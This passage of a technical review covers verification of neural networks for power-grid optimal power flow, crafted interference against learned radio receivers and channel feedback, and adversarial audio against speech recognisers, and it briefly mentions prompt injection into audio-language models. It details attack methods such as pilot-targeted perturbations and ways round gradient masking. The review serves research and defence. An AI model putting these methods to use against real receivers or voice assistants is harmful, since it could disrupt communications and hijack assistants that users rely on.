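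ν = max over d in D of max( c(d) − c_max, c_min − c(d), 0 )

If ν is zero, no demand in D makes the prediction break that limit. Otherwise, ν is the size of the worst breach, in units an engineer can compare with the equipment's rating.

Sampling many demands and keeping the largest violation gives a lower bound on ν. Mixed-integer programming can find ν itself when the physics is linear. It describes each ReLU, with input z between a negative l and a positive u and with output y, by four inequalities and a variable b that is either 0 or 1:

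y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

These constraints force y to equal z when b is 1 and to equal zero when b is 0. A standard solver then searches over all values of b and d together for the largest violation. Bound propagation is faster and works on larger networks, but it gives only an upper bound on ν.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with mixed-integer programming on DC-OPF neural networks for test grids of 9 to 300 buses, drawing 100,000 demands per grid. On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation at a test demand averaged 8 MW, and the worst among the samples was 149 MW. The solver found a demand that caused a violation of 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The largest line-limit violation was 16 MW among the samples and 511 MW with the solver. Preparing and solving the problems took about five minutes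 per neural network on a laptop.

The worst demands were at the edges of the range, where random samples seldom fall. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they were equal in size and varied independently, total demand would be between 76% and 84% of its maximum in nearly every sample, although the range allows anything from 60% to 100%. The worst generator violation was often at the slack bus, where one generator makes up the difference between total demand and the other generators' predicted output. If 18 predictions are each 10 MW too low, the slack generator has to supply an extra 180 MW.

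The worst violations could be larger than those Venzke and colleagues found, although they call their results exact guarantees. If a ReLU was always on or always off across the 100,000 samples, they fixed it in that state for the search, which excluded any demand that would have switched it. On average, they fixed more than half of the ReLUs this way. The violations they did find are real, because each comes with a demand that produces it.

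### Training against the worst case

In AC-OPF, products of voltages make the mixed-integer problem quadratic and often intractable. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025, revised 2026), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues used bound propagation instead and compared two designs on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each grid, they generated 55,000 demand scenarios with loads at 60% to 100% of nominal and kept 5,000 for testing.

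The learned model predicts each generator's active power and voltage, and a conventional power-flow solver calculates the rest of the grid's state so that supply matches demand exactly. But bounds cannot be propagated through an iterative solver, so the team could verify only the generators' active power and voltage.

The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus as a pair of numbers, v1 and v2, which together give its size and phase. Simple formulas supply everything else. Multiplying the voltages by a matrix that describes the lines gives the currents, i1 and i2, and the active power p and reactive power q entering the grid at a bus are

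p = v1·i1 + v2·i2 and q = v2·i1 − v1·i2

This makes every limit verifiable. It also makes the voltage network 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional AC-OPF solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network. But the predicted voltages may correspond to a different demand from the real one.

The team trained each design with and without a penalty on worst-case violations. To compute the penalty, they propagated the whole demand range through the network and averaged the upper bounds on the violations. Gradient descent can then reduce those bounds along with the ordinary prediction error. The 2021 paper *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* had penalised violations only at individual training points, which cut the worst generator violation by at least 25%. The newer penalty also covers the demands between those points.

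Bounding the AC equations takes two approximations. The size of a voltage is √(v1² + v2²), which linear bounds cannot represent, so the team replaces it with max(|v1|, |v2|) + 0.414·min(|v1|, |v2|), which is never too low and at most about 8% too high. They also enclose each product of a voltage and a current between planes, which fit more closely when both factors have narrow ranges. Training therefore starts with 50 rounds on the ordinary loss, then adds penalties on voltages and currents, and adds the generator penalties only after round 300.

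After training, the team used a stronger verifier that adds branch and bound. It can only check whether a violation always stays below a given threshold, so they ran a binary search over thresholds. A proof lowers the upper bound on the worst violation, and a counterexample raises the lower bound. If the verifier runs out of time, the search tries a higher threshold and keeps the last upper bound it proved. The final figure is therefore an upper bound on the violation.

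The table gives the violations of generators' active-power limits. By the convention of these test grids, one unit is 100 MW.

| Grid and network | Worst in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Worst in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Verified ceiling, ordinary training | Verified ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
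| 300 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 57 buses, voltage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses, voltage | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses, voltage | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3820 | 4.66 |

No power network broke an active-power limit in testing, yet even with the penalty the verifier could not rule out violations of 114 to 1,650 MW. The penalty cut the power networks' ceilings by about 45% on two grids and by more than 80% on the other two. (The paper's text says at least 55%, which doesn't match its table.)

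The voltage networks' ceiling on line violations also fell, to zero on the 57-bus grid and by at least a factor of seven on the others. On the 793-bus grid, the ceiling on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage. Training that network took 28 hours instead of 20. The lowest-cost accuracy of any network in the study was 95.8%.

The true worst case is somewhere between the test result and the ceiling, so a high ceiling doesn't mean that sampling missed an error that large. For the 118-bus voltage network with the penalty, the range is 148 to 232 MW, which is narrow enough to be useful. For the 793-bus voltage network without the penalty, it is 75 to 382,000 MW, and the upper figure is about 29 times the demand of the entire grid. The penalty left the test results about the same or slightly worse, so much of the improvement in the ceilings may come from making the networks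 easier to bound rather than from reducing their actual worst-case errors. Easier bounding is still valuable because an engineer can rely only on what the verifier proves.

On the 793-bus grid, the penalty also made the voltage network's predictions less consistent with real demand. The demand implied by the predictions matched the real demand at individual loads by an average of 84.9% for active power, down from 89.5%, and 72.0% for reactive power, down from 81.7%. Across the whole grid, the mismatches were 1.3% for active power and 2.5% for reactive power, above the 1% that the team considered acceptable.

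### Errors that obey the physics

An attack can show that large errors do occur. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, attacked CANOS-PF, a network with about 7.5 million parameters that passes information between neighbouring buses along the lines. It approximates AC power flow, the calculation of the grid's state for fixed generator settings, which involves no cost minimisation. Parker trained it on a 14-bus grid and put the network and the true power-flow equations into one optimisation problem, so every adversarial example comes with a physically consistent state of the grid.

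In the first experiment, Parker maximised the gap between the network's output and the true value. The gap reached 3.7 units for reactive power and 0.08 of nominal for voltage. In the second, Parker searched for the smallest change to a training input that makes the network predict an acceptable voltage, at least 0.94 of nominal, when the true voltage is 0.90 or lower. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only one or two of the input's values. In one case, lowering the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough.

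Generator voltages are close to their lower limit in most of these examples, and Parker suggests adding more such cases to the training data. The search was local and kept every load fixed, so worse examples probably exist. The solver did not converge in the 26 failed attempts.

The verification competition includes a related task called ml4acopf. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, each problem starts from a demand with a known valid solution, allows limited changes to it, and asks whether the network's predicted solution keeps violations within a tolerance. The task covers four types of constraint:

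- power balance at each bus
- the thermal limits of lines
- the output limits of generators
- the voltage limits of buses

Nine networks with 22 to 402 inputs give 69 problems. The competition's format could not express sines and cosines, so the task's designers added layers to the networks to calculate each violation.

The best tool settled 68 of the 69 problems in 2026, proving 62 and finding counterexamples for six. The designers had chosen only problems on which a simple projected gradient descent attack would fail, including those six. But the problems test local robustness within tolerances that the designers picked, so a high score does not mean that verifiers can bound the worst error over a grid's full range of demand.

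### Can those demands happen, and would they do harm?

One objection to worst-case results is that they may rely on impossible demands. A box lets every load vary independently, whereas real loads rise and fall together as the weather and time of day change. Giraud and colleagues gave their training data a correlation of 0.75 between loads, but they verified the networks over the entire box. Their upper bounds on the error therefore cover many combinations that were rare in the training data and that real customers may never produce.

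Some demands may also have no valid answer. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, study how small a change in load can leave no set of generator outputs that respects every limit. Any prediction for such a demand violates at least one limit, so the network can't be blamed for the violation. Finding the smallest change is hard even for a linear model of the grid. On a 14-bus grid, a leading commercial solver still could not rule out an arbitrarily small change after an hour.

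Analysts can shrink the box to exclude impossible demands. The method of Venzke and colleagues accepts any linear restriction on demand, such as a cap on the total, although their experiments used a plain box. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) shows how to build linear constraints into the fast verifiers too. Each restriction needs evidence, though, because an attacker who controls thousands of household appliances could create a demand pattern that appears in no historical record.

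Loose bounds are a more serious problem for the voltage networks. Giraud and colleagues tested this by narrowing the demand range towards a single point. The power networks' error bounds fell almost to zero, but the voltage networks' bounds stayed high even for tiny ranges, which the team attributes to the nonlinear formulas and limited computing time. Some lines also greatly amplify errors. In the paper's example, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50 units.

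Even a real violation may do little harm, because operators can respond to it. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, measured the system-level effect directly. Their networks choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. The analysis looks for the inputs that leave the most customers without power after the generators have been readjusted as well as possible:

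max over inputs of [ min over generator settings of (demand left unserved) ]

On grids of 14, 24 and 118 buses, the search found between 1.1 and 3.6 times as much unserved demand as the worst of 100 random samples. These results are lower bounds, so the true worst case could be higher. In the example examined, the worst case found combined high active demand with low reactive demand at most buses. Active and reactive demand usually rise together, so this case may be unrealistic.

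### Use it, add a margin or call the solver

An operator can use a prediction directly if the verified upper bound on violations of each limit is zero or within an agreed tolerance. None of the networks that Giraud and colleagues tested meets that standard over the full range of demand. For example, the 57-bus voltage network has no line violations, but its generators could exceed their limits by up to 73 MW.

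If the ceiling on the error is small, a safety margin can cover it. Suppose a network may exceed a voltage limit by up to 0.02. Engineers can tighten the limit by 0.02 in the training examples, retrain the network and verify it again, though the resulting schedules will be somewhat more expensive. A ceiling of 0.35 is too large for this, because the permitted band is often only 0.12 wide. Giraud and colleagues point out that software can clip a generator's setting to its limit. That keeps the generator safe, but another generator then has to make up the difference, which changes the flows on the lines.

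When the ceiling on the error is too high to cover with a safety margin, the operator needs to check the prediction before using it. For a single known demand, the operator can run an ordinary power-flow calculation on the predicted settings, compare the result with every limit, and call the full solver if it violates any of them. This check requires no proof about the network, and the power network's 40- to 140-fold speedup already accounts for the calculation. The case for verification is therefore strongest for the voltage network, which loses most of its speed advantage if every answer needs a separate power-flow calculation.

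Some methods force every output to satisfy the grid's limits. Agah and colleagues tested one for DC-OPF that produced no violations even after they corrupted its training data. The cost of the outputs remains uncertain, and *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) addresses the worst case.

Operators can also use the network only for a narrower range of demand than it was trained on, if its worst-case error there is acceptable, and use the conventional solver for the rest. Venzke and colleagues tested networks trained on loads of 60% to 100%. When they restricted each load to between 68% and 92%, every worst-case figure on the three grids they examined fell below a fifth of its original value.

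## Can a weak interfering signal defeat a learned radio receiver?

A radio receiver takes its input from the open air, so an attacker with a transmitter can add to that input without touching the equipment. Every receiver also has to cope with ordinary disturbances that arrive the same way, including electronic noise, other transmitters, and late copies of the wanted signal that have bounced off walls.

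A transmitter sends data by varying the strength and phase of a radio wave, and its modulation is the scheme that turns bits into those variations. The channel, meaning all the paths between the two antennas combined, changes the signal's strength and phase by different amounts at different frequencies. The receiver samples the wave that arrives and stores each sample as two numbers. So that the receiver can correct for the channel, the transmitter includes pilots, which are symbols the receiver already knows. The receiver estimates the channel by comparing the pilots that arrive with the originals.

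Engineers have trained neural networks for several parts of this chain. Some identify a signal's modulation from the samples alone, a task called modulation recognition. According to *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), civilian networks can use it to share spectrum and spot abnormal signals, while armed forces use it to intercept or jam an opponent's communications. Others handle channel feedback, which is needed when a base station transmits and receives on different frequencies and so can't measure the outgoing channel itself. The phone measures the channel, one network compresses the measurement into a short message, and a second network at the base station expands it.

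A neural receiver replaces more of the conventional design. It takes in the received samples and outputs a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each transmitted bit. The sign of the LLR gives the bit's more likely value, and its size gives the confidence. A conventional error-correcting decoder then recovers the data from the LLRs.

### Measuring an attack in decibels

For a radio signal, the natural limit on a perturbation is its power. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is

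PSR = 10 · log10(perturbation power / signal power)

in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, and at −20 dB a hundredth.

Strong enough interference defeats any receiver, with or without a neural network. Errors at −10 dB therefore don't show that a receiver is vulnerable to specially designed interference. The proper baseline is random interference of the same power, since only the damage beyond that baseline is due to the crafted signal's shape. Researchers can also compare how much power crafted and random interference each need to cause the same damage.

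In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) proposed measuring a perturbation by its perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and its perturbation-to-noise ratio, which in decibels is the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio. They suggested treating a perturbation as practically imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise already present.

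### Recognising a modulation

Research on weak-signal attacks against learned radio receivers starts with a 2019 journal paper by Sadeghi and Larsson. They attacked a convolutional network that sorts synthetic signals of 128 samples into 11 modulations. For each wrong label, their white-box attack computes the gradient towards that label and finds the smallest step in that direction that changes the network's answer. It then uses the smallest of these steps. At all three noise levels they examined, a perturbation about as strong as the noise made the network wrong every time.

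For that attack, the attacker has to know the signal in advance and synchronize the interference exactly with it. The pair therefore built a universal perturbation, a single waveform meant to work on any signal. They derived it from the direction that the gradients of many signals have most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB it halved the network's accuracy and did far more damage than noise of equal power. A version designed on a different network and shifted by a random amount in time was nearly as effective. However, they added the waveform directly to the received samples, so the results do not account for how the path from the attacker to the receiver would change it.

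A sender can also perturb its own transmission so that an eavesdropper can't identify the modulation. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) describe a battlefield example in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, and *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) studies the same use. This is physically easier than an attack from outside because the signal and the perturbation leave the same antenna and stay aligned, but the intended receiver must still be able to read the message.

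The eavesdropper's usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, but it works less well in small devices. In tests by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, a large network trained this way was right 86.3% of the time when the perturbation was 30 dB below the noise and 63.1% when it was 10 dB below. A compact network with less than a third as many weights scored 78.8% and 50.8%. The team then trained the compact network to reproduce the large one's internal attention pattern, and they report better results than five earlier methods achieved.

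In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead clean the signal before classifying it. They train their denoising network on clean signals mixed with random noise, using no attacked signals. Training takes 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.7 for adversarial training. With 24 modulations and one fixed denoising setting, accuracy was 70% on unattacked signals and between 23% and 66% under seven kinds of attack. Under the strongest setting of one attack, accuracy was 60%, compared with 30% for adversarial training. A gentler denoising setting raised accuracy on unattacked signals to 80% but removed less of the strongest perturbations.

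These figures probably overstate the denoiser's protection. An attacker who knew about the denoiser would compute gradients through it, but Liu and colleagues describe no attack that takes it into account. Their results suggest that the attacks targeted the classifier alone. AutoAttack, a suite of four methods that normally does at least as much damage as projected gradient descent, did less here, and the most damaging method was one known for perturbations that transfer well between networks.

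### How the decoder hid the weakness

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026), an October study from Nokia and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, shows how easily an evaluation can miss such a weakness. The study simulates the 5G uplink, in which a phone with one antenna transmits to a base station with two. Each transmission spans 128 narrow frequency bands and 14 time slots, so the two antennas together receive 3,584 complex samples. These samples carry 1,392 data bits, which the error-correcting code expands to 2,784.

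The team attacked two receivers, the 4.86-million-parameter NeuralReceiver and a reduced version of DeepRx with 0.64 million. They measured the block error rate, the share of transmissions that still contain an error after decoding.

The first and most obvious attack was designed to raise the error in the final decoded bits, using gradients computed backwards through the decoder and the neural receiver. Single-step and 100-step versions gave almost the same error rates as random noise at every power. At −8 dB or below, neither version nor the noise raised the error rate above its level without interference. An evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that the receivers were as robust to a crafted signal as to noise.

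The cause was gradient masking in the decoder, which uses a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. In such a code, each of many small groups of bits must contain an even number of ones. In each of ten rounds, every group tells each of its bits what value the other bits imply. To combine two LLRs a and b, the decoder computes

2 · tanh⁻¹( tanh(a/2) · tanh(b/2) )

Because tanh flattens for large inputs, the result depends almost entirely on the less certain of the two LLRs. Combining 20 and 5 gives almost exactly 5, and changing the 20 to 19 moves the result by less than a millionth. When reception is good, most LLRs are large, and a small change in the received signal has almost no effect after a few rounds.

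Saini and colleagues measured this by computing the size of the gradient after each round. For NeuralReceiver, it fell from about 10⁻³ after the first round to 10⁻⁷ after the fifth, and for DeepRx it reached 10⁻⁹ after the fourth. The attack rescales every gradient to a standard length, so a small gradient would still be useful if its direction were reliable, but these values are at the limit of numerical precision.

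The flattening of tanh may be only part of the explanation, because the usual measure of bit error also flattens once the decoder is confident and right. At an LLR of 16, the measure's slope is about 10⁻⁷. Both effects arise as the decoder becomes more confident, and the measurements don't separate them.

The team then tried two ways around the problem. One attack adds up the bit errors after every decoding round, so that the early rounds, whose gradients are still usable, guide the search. The other targets the LLRs that enter the decoder, so the gradient never has to pass through the decoder itself. It pushes the bits that the receiver has wrong or only weakly right further towards the wrong value, and leaves out the bits that are confidently right. The researchers still run the decoder when they count errors.

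Both attacks worked. When the team designed a perturbation for one particular channel, with the noise and the transmitted bits also known, nearly every block failed, even at −12 dB. A more realistic attacker has to choose the waveform before seeing the channel, so they also applied the perturbations unchanged to new channels. For NeuralReceiver, about half of all blocks failed on these new channels at the following powers:

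| Interference | PSR | Power relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the LLRs entering the decoder | −10 dB | 10% |
| Attack on the errors after every round | −5 dB | 32% |
| Random noise | −1.5 dB | 71% |

The first and last rows differ by 8.5 dB, so noise needs about seven times the power of the crafted signal to cause the same error rate. Disrupting DeepRx to that error rate took 1 to 3 dB more power than disrupting NeuralReceiver. At −8 dB, the better attack caused 63% of NeuralReceiver's blocks and 29% of DeepRx's to fail. DeepRx's error rate was about 10,000 times its rate under noise, but the ratio is that large mainly because noise at that power causes almost no errors.

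The two attacks differed most in how well they transferred. At −12 dB on new channels, the attack on the decoder's rounds caused about 1 in 7,000 of NeuralReceiver's blocks to fail, while the attack on the incoming LLRs caused 23% to fail. The LLR attack concentrated its power on the time slots that carry pilots, although it was designed without knowledge of the grid's layout. Pilots stay in the same place when the channel changes, so interference there remains effective.

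Saini and colleagues added the perturbation directly at the antennas and assumed perfect timing. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the receiver model, not as an attack that could be carried out over the air.

### Correct bits that describe the wrong channel

Pilots are also the weak point in channel feedback. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who transmits while a phone is listening to pilots from a base station with 32 antennas. The phone forms a false estimate of the channel, and a neural network compresses it to 208 bits. Error checks protect those bits in transit, and the simulation assumes that they arrive intact, so the checks detect nothing wrong.

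The base station uses the reconstructed channel to aim its transmission at the phone, so errors in the reconstruction can misdirect the beam. In the table, the attacker transmits at −4 dB relative to the pilots, or 40% of their energy, and most of its signal reaches the phone by a direct path. An error of 100% has as much energy as the channel itself.

| Interference during the pilots | Error in the base station's channel | Data rate (bit/s per Hz) |
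|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 3.29 |
| Random noise | 9% | 3.28 |
| Random noise aimed at the phone | 36% | 2.99 |
| Signal designed to mislead the phone's estimate | 66% | 2.66 |
| Signal designed to mislead the final reconstruction | 121% | 2.43 |

The attacker in this study also has 32 antennas, and interference from an aimed beam arrives much stronger than unaimed noise transmitted at the same power. Comparing the crafted signal in the last row with unaimed noise would therefore mix the effect of the waveform with the effect of aiming. Aimed noise is a better baseline because the energy it delivers to the phone is within 0.1 dB of the crafted signal's, so the increase from 36% to 121% comes mainly from the waveform.

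The signal designed to mislead the phone caused almost twice as much error in the phone's own channel estimate as a comparable signal designed against the whole chain. But it did less harm at the base station, because compression and reconstruction removed more of its effect. A test that measures only the error in the channel estimate can therefore misidentify the worst attack.

Zhai and colleagues defended the two feedback networks by retraining them alongside an attack that kept adapting to them. This reduced the error under the original attack from 121% to 44%, but a new attack optimised against the retrained networks raised it to 59%. The data rate recovered only from 2.43 to 2.59, less than a fifth of the loss caused by the attack. At a higher attack power, it recovered more, from 1.68 to 2.25. The researchers trained a separate defence for each type of attacker's channel and each attack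 power, but a real operator could not choose the right one in advance.

### What the air does to an attack

The channel between the attacker and the receiver weakens a perturbation and rotates its phase. Suppose the attacker has computed the most damaging perturbation, and it arrives with strength g and its phase rotated by φ. For small perturbations, the increase in the loss is proportional to g · cos φ. The attack has its full effect when φ is zero, almost none at a quarter turn, and slightly helps the receiver at half a turn. If the attacker can't predict φ, these effects average out to about zero, and the attacker needs a larger waveform or one less sensitive to phase.

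With many reflected paths, φ also varies with frequency. Late arrival has a similar effect, because a delay rotates the phase at each frequency by a different amount. The random time shifts that Sadeghi and Larsson tried cover only part of this problem. In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues name lack of synchronisation and the channel's effect as the two difficulties peculiar to radio.

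*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier publications related to attacks on wireless autoencoders, in which the transmitter and receiver are neural networks trained together. According to its table, only four of the 17 model the channel from the attacker to the receiver.

Zhai and colleagues did include this path and measured how much it matters. They compared an attacker who knows only the statistics of its channel with one who knows the channel exactly, again at −4 dB:

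| Attacker's path to the phone | Error if the attacker knows only the statistics | Error if the attacker knows the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path 10 times as strong as the reflections | 121% | 134% |
| Direct path 2.5 times as strong | 94% | 136% |
| Reflections only | 14% | 134% |

An attacker who can't measure the channel does little damage when there is no direct path, where the error is 8% without an attack. When the direct path is strong, knowing the channel exactly adds little to the attack. The attack also worked when the assumed channel statistics were somewhat wrong. At −2 dB, a waveform designed for a weaker direct path still caused an error of 160%, compared with 192% for one designed for the right conditions.

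In this simulation, even the attacker with only statistics knows the direction and phase of the direct path. At the study's carrier frequency of 2 GHz, the wavelength is 15 cm, so moving the attacker 7.5 cm closer to the phone would rotate that phase by half a turn. The transfer tests varied the strength of the direct path but not its phase. The results for a strong direct path may therefore overstate how well the attack works when the attacker or the target is walking or driving.

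### Sensing people and objects with radio

Wi-Fi can also act as a sensor. A person moving through a room changes how the signal reflects, and a neural network can use the resulting changes in the channel to recognise a fall or identify someone by gait. An attacker can disturb these channel measurements.

In most attacks on these systems, researchers still change the recorded data rather than the radio signal, according to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025). It also describes physical attacks. One jams the channel measurements. Another hides a perturbation in the opening section of Wi-Fi packets, which receivers use to estimate the channel. The survey reports that the second attack has a high success rate and little effect on communication.

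In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) tested how much digital attacks overstate the danger when they ignore physical limits. They attacked five types of network on four public datasets, first with no physical restrictions and then only with perturbations that vary across time, frequency and antennas as real radio signals do. The restrictions drastically reduced the success rate and made the attacks take much more computation. Networks that recognise activities were easy to fool, while those that identify people were highly robust, and simple networks were consistently more robust than large ones. Part of the drop may have occurred because successful attacks were harder to find under the restrictions, not because the networks were more robust to them.

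An attacker may not need to transmit a signal to fool a radar. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites MetaWave, which attacks millimetre-wave sensing with tags made of engineered materials, and TileMask, which uses passive reflections against the radar object detectors of self-driving cars. It also cites Loki, which misleads indoor positioning through the placement of objects. The PSR isn't a natural limit for these attacks, because the attacker supplies no power. The perturbation set has to describe which objects someone could build and where they could put them.

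### Replacing a conventional receiver

The first reason to doubt a learned receiver has nothing to do with attackers. In a November paper on a neural receiver trained for a single site, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured real 5G transmissions in a corridor. They compared a conventional receiver with two neural ones, one trained on the industry's standard channel models and the other on 28,671 simulated channels from a digital copy of that corridor. The rates are in megabits per second:

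| Position of the transmitter | Conventional | Neural, standard training | Neural, trained for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in direct view | 15.5 | 9.5 | 23.9 |
| 4, around a corner | 4.1 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| 5, out of view | 3.4 | 0 | 3.7 |

The site-trained receiver was the fastest at all five positions tested, so there is a good case for using it in that corridor. The neural receiver with standard training was slower than the conventional one at each position in the table. An operator can't approve neural receivers as a class from these results and has to test each trained network at the site where it will be used. The team ran no attacks and did not test the site-trained receiver in another building.

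A security test needs more than the standard attack. The attacks on the two 5G receivers looked harmless until Saini and colleagues computed gradients without going through the decoder, so a tester should try this method before reporting that a receiver is robust. Formal proofs cannot yet replace such tests, because the work that Saini and colleagues cite used interval analysis to verify only stand-alone neural decoders with short codes on a simplified channel, not complete receivers with millions of parameters.

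The most useful missing experiment is a crafted attack on a conventional receiver. Saini and colleagues compared crafted signals with noise, but only on neural receivers. The most effective attack concentrated on the pilots, which conventional receivers also rely on. If a conventional receiver is just as sensitive to a disturbance in its pilots, replacing it with a neural one adds no new weakness of this kind.

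How serious the threat is in practice also depends on the attacker's alternatives. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so an attacker could match a sevenfold reduction in power by placing an ordinary noise jammer about 2.7 times closer. An attacker who only wants to block a link may find it simpler to use a stronger amplifier than to design a waveform that requires knowledge of the receiver. A crafted signal is more attractive to an attacker who wants to be hard to detect.

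Falling back to a conventional receiver is technically easy. In Chen and colleagues' base station, the neural and conventional receivers work with the same transmitted signal and pass their results to the same decoder, so the phone doesn't have to change. The decoder can usually detect when a block is wrong, and the base station could switch to the conventional receiver after a run of failures at a signal strength that normally produces few. None of these studies tests such a rule, and it would help only if the conventional receiver withstands the same interference.

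Compressed channel feedback gives no such warning, because the false report arrives without bit errors. To catch it, the base station would have to detect that its beam is delivering less data than the report predicts, or check the pilots for interference.

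## Do crafted sounds still work through a loudspeaker in a room?

An attacker can play a crafted sound to a voice assistant through a loudspeaker, but the sound must still work after the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the microphone have distorted it. Early attacks that could make a neural speech recogniser write any chosen sentence failed under these conditions. Some newer attacks work, at least over short distances. Attackers also have more to gain now that assistants built on language models can send emails and make payments.

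### Turning a waveform into text

A speech recording is typically a list of 16,000 numbers per second. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that cuts this list into 50 frames per second and measures how strong each frame is at different frequencies. A network with a memory of earlier frames then gives every frame a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank symbol. To produce text, the software merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so the frames "a a b – – b" become "abb". Many sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum over all of them:

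P(phrase) = Σ over sequences s that reduce to the phrase [ P1(s1) · P2(s2) · … · Pn(sn) ]

Pi(si) is the probability of symbol si in frame i. The attack raises this probability for a false transcript, just as training raises it for the correct one.

An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label, but an attack on a speech recogniser has to steer a whole sequence, which is 150 frames for a three-second recording, because one wrong letter changes the text. Newer recognisers often write the text piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, but the attacker still has to control all of them. Garbling a transcript is easier than producing a chosen phrase, but usually less useful. Carlini and Wagner found that a one-step attack could garble a phrase but not turn it into a chosen one. With a many-step attack, each extra letter in the target required the added sound to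 be about 0.1 dB louder, and an empty transcript was easier to produce than any specific phrase.

One attack used full knowledge of the recogniser to make it transcribe each of 100 clips as ten different phrases, and it succeeded every time. The altered clips worked as digital files but not when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone. Even slight random noise could undo them. Versions that withstood noise had to be about 10 dB louder, and those that withstood MP3 compression about 15 dB louder.

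### Limits on loudness and on audibility

The simplest perturbation set for sound limits the loudness of the change relative to the original:

level = 20 · log10(largest change / largest value in the original)

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged −31 dB on this scale, so their peaks were about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech's. (The perturbation-to-signal ratio used for radio compares average power, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.)

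A limit on loudness is a poor guide to what people hear. A faint hiss stands out in a pause, while a much stronger sound can go unnoticed under a loud vowel. This is auditory masking, in which a loud tone hides a quieter one nearby in frequency. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a perturbation set from it. For every window of about an eighth of a second, a standard model of hearing gives a threshold θ(k), the level below which the original recording hides any added sound at frequency k. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation there, the attack adds this penalty to its loss:

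average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

The penalty is zero when the perturbation stays below the masking threshold at every frequency. In a listening test with headphones, people reported noise in 23% of the masked clips, 19% of the untouched recordings and 66% of the clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When they heard a masked clip next to the original, they correctly picked the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All 1,000 masked clips fooled the recogniser when fed to it directly as audio files.

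Formats such as MP3 can remove masked perturbations because they save space by discarding sound that people can't hear. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, left masking out of their comparisons because earlier work had removed such perturbations with simple filters. Their own attack filters the clip so that it sounds slightly reverberant, rather than adding separate noise.

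Defences often cover only the kinds of perturbation their designers had in mind. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested this on Whisper, a widely used family of speech recognisers. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. One earlier attack on the waveform raised the rate to 99.5% on an undefended model, but only to about 6% after adversarial training, which is close to the rate for clean speech. Liao and colleagues instead altered an internal description of the speech and rebuilt the sound from it, and error rates were 67% to 71% despite the same defences. They limited how much the internal description could change, which doesn't by itself guarantee that a person could still follow the words.

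### Simulating the room

Sound reaches a microphone directly and again as echoes. If x is the sound played, the microphone receives

y(t) = Σ over delays d of [ h(d) · x(t − d) ] + noise(t)

where h(d) is the strength of the sound that arrives after delay d. Simulators calculate h from the room's dimensions and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, treating each reflection as another loudspeaker behind the wall. The attacker doesn't know the room, so the attack optimises over many simulated ones, as in expectation over transformation.

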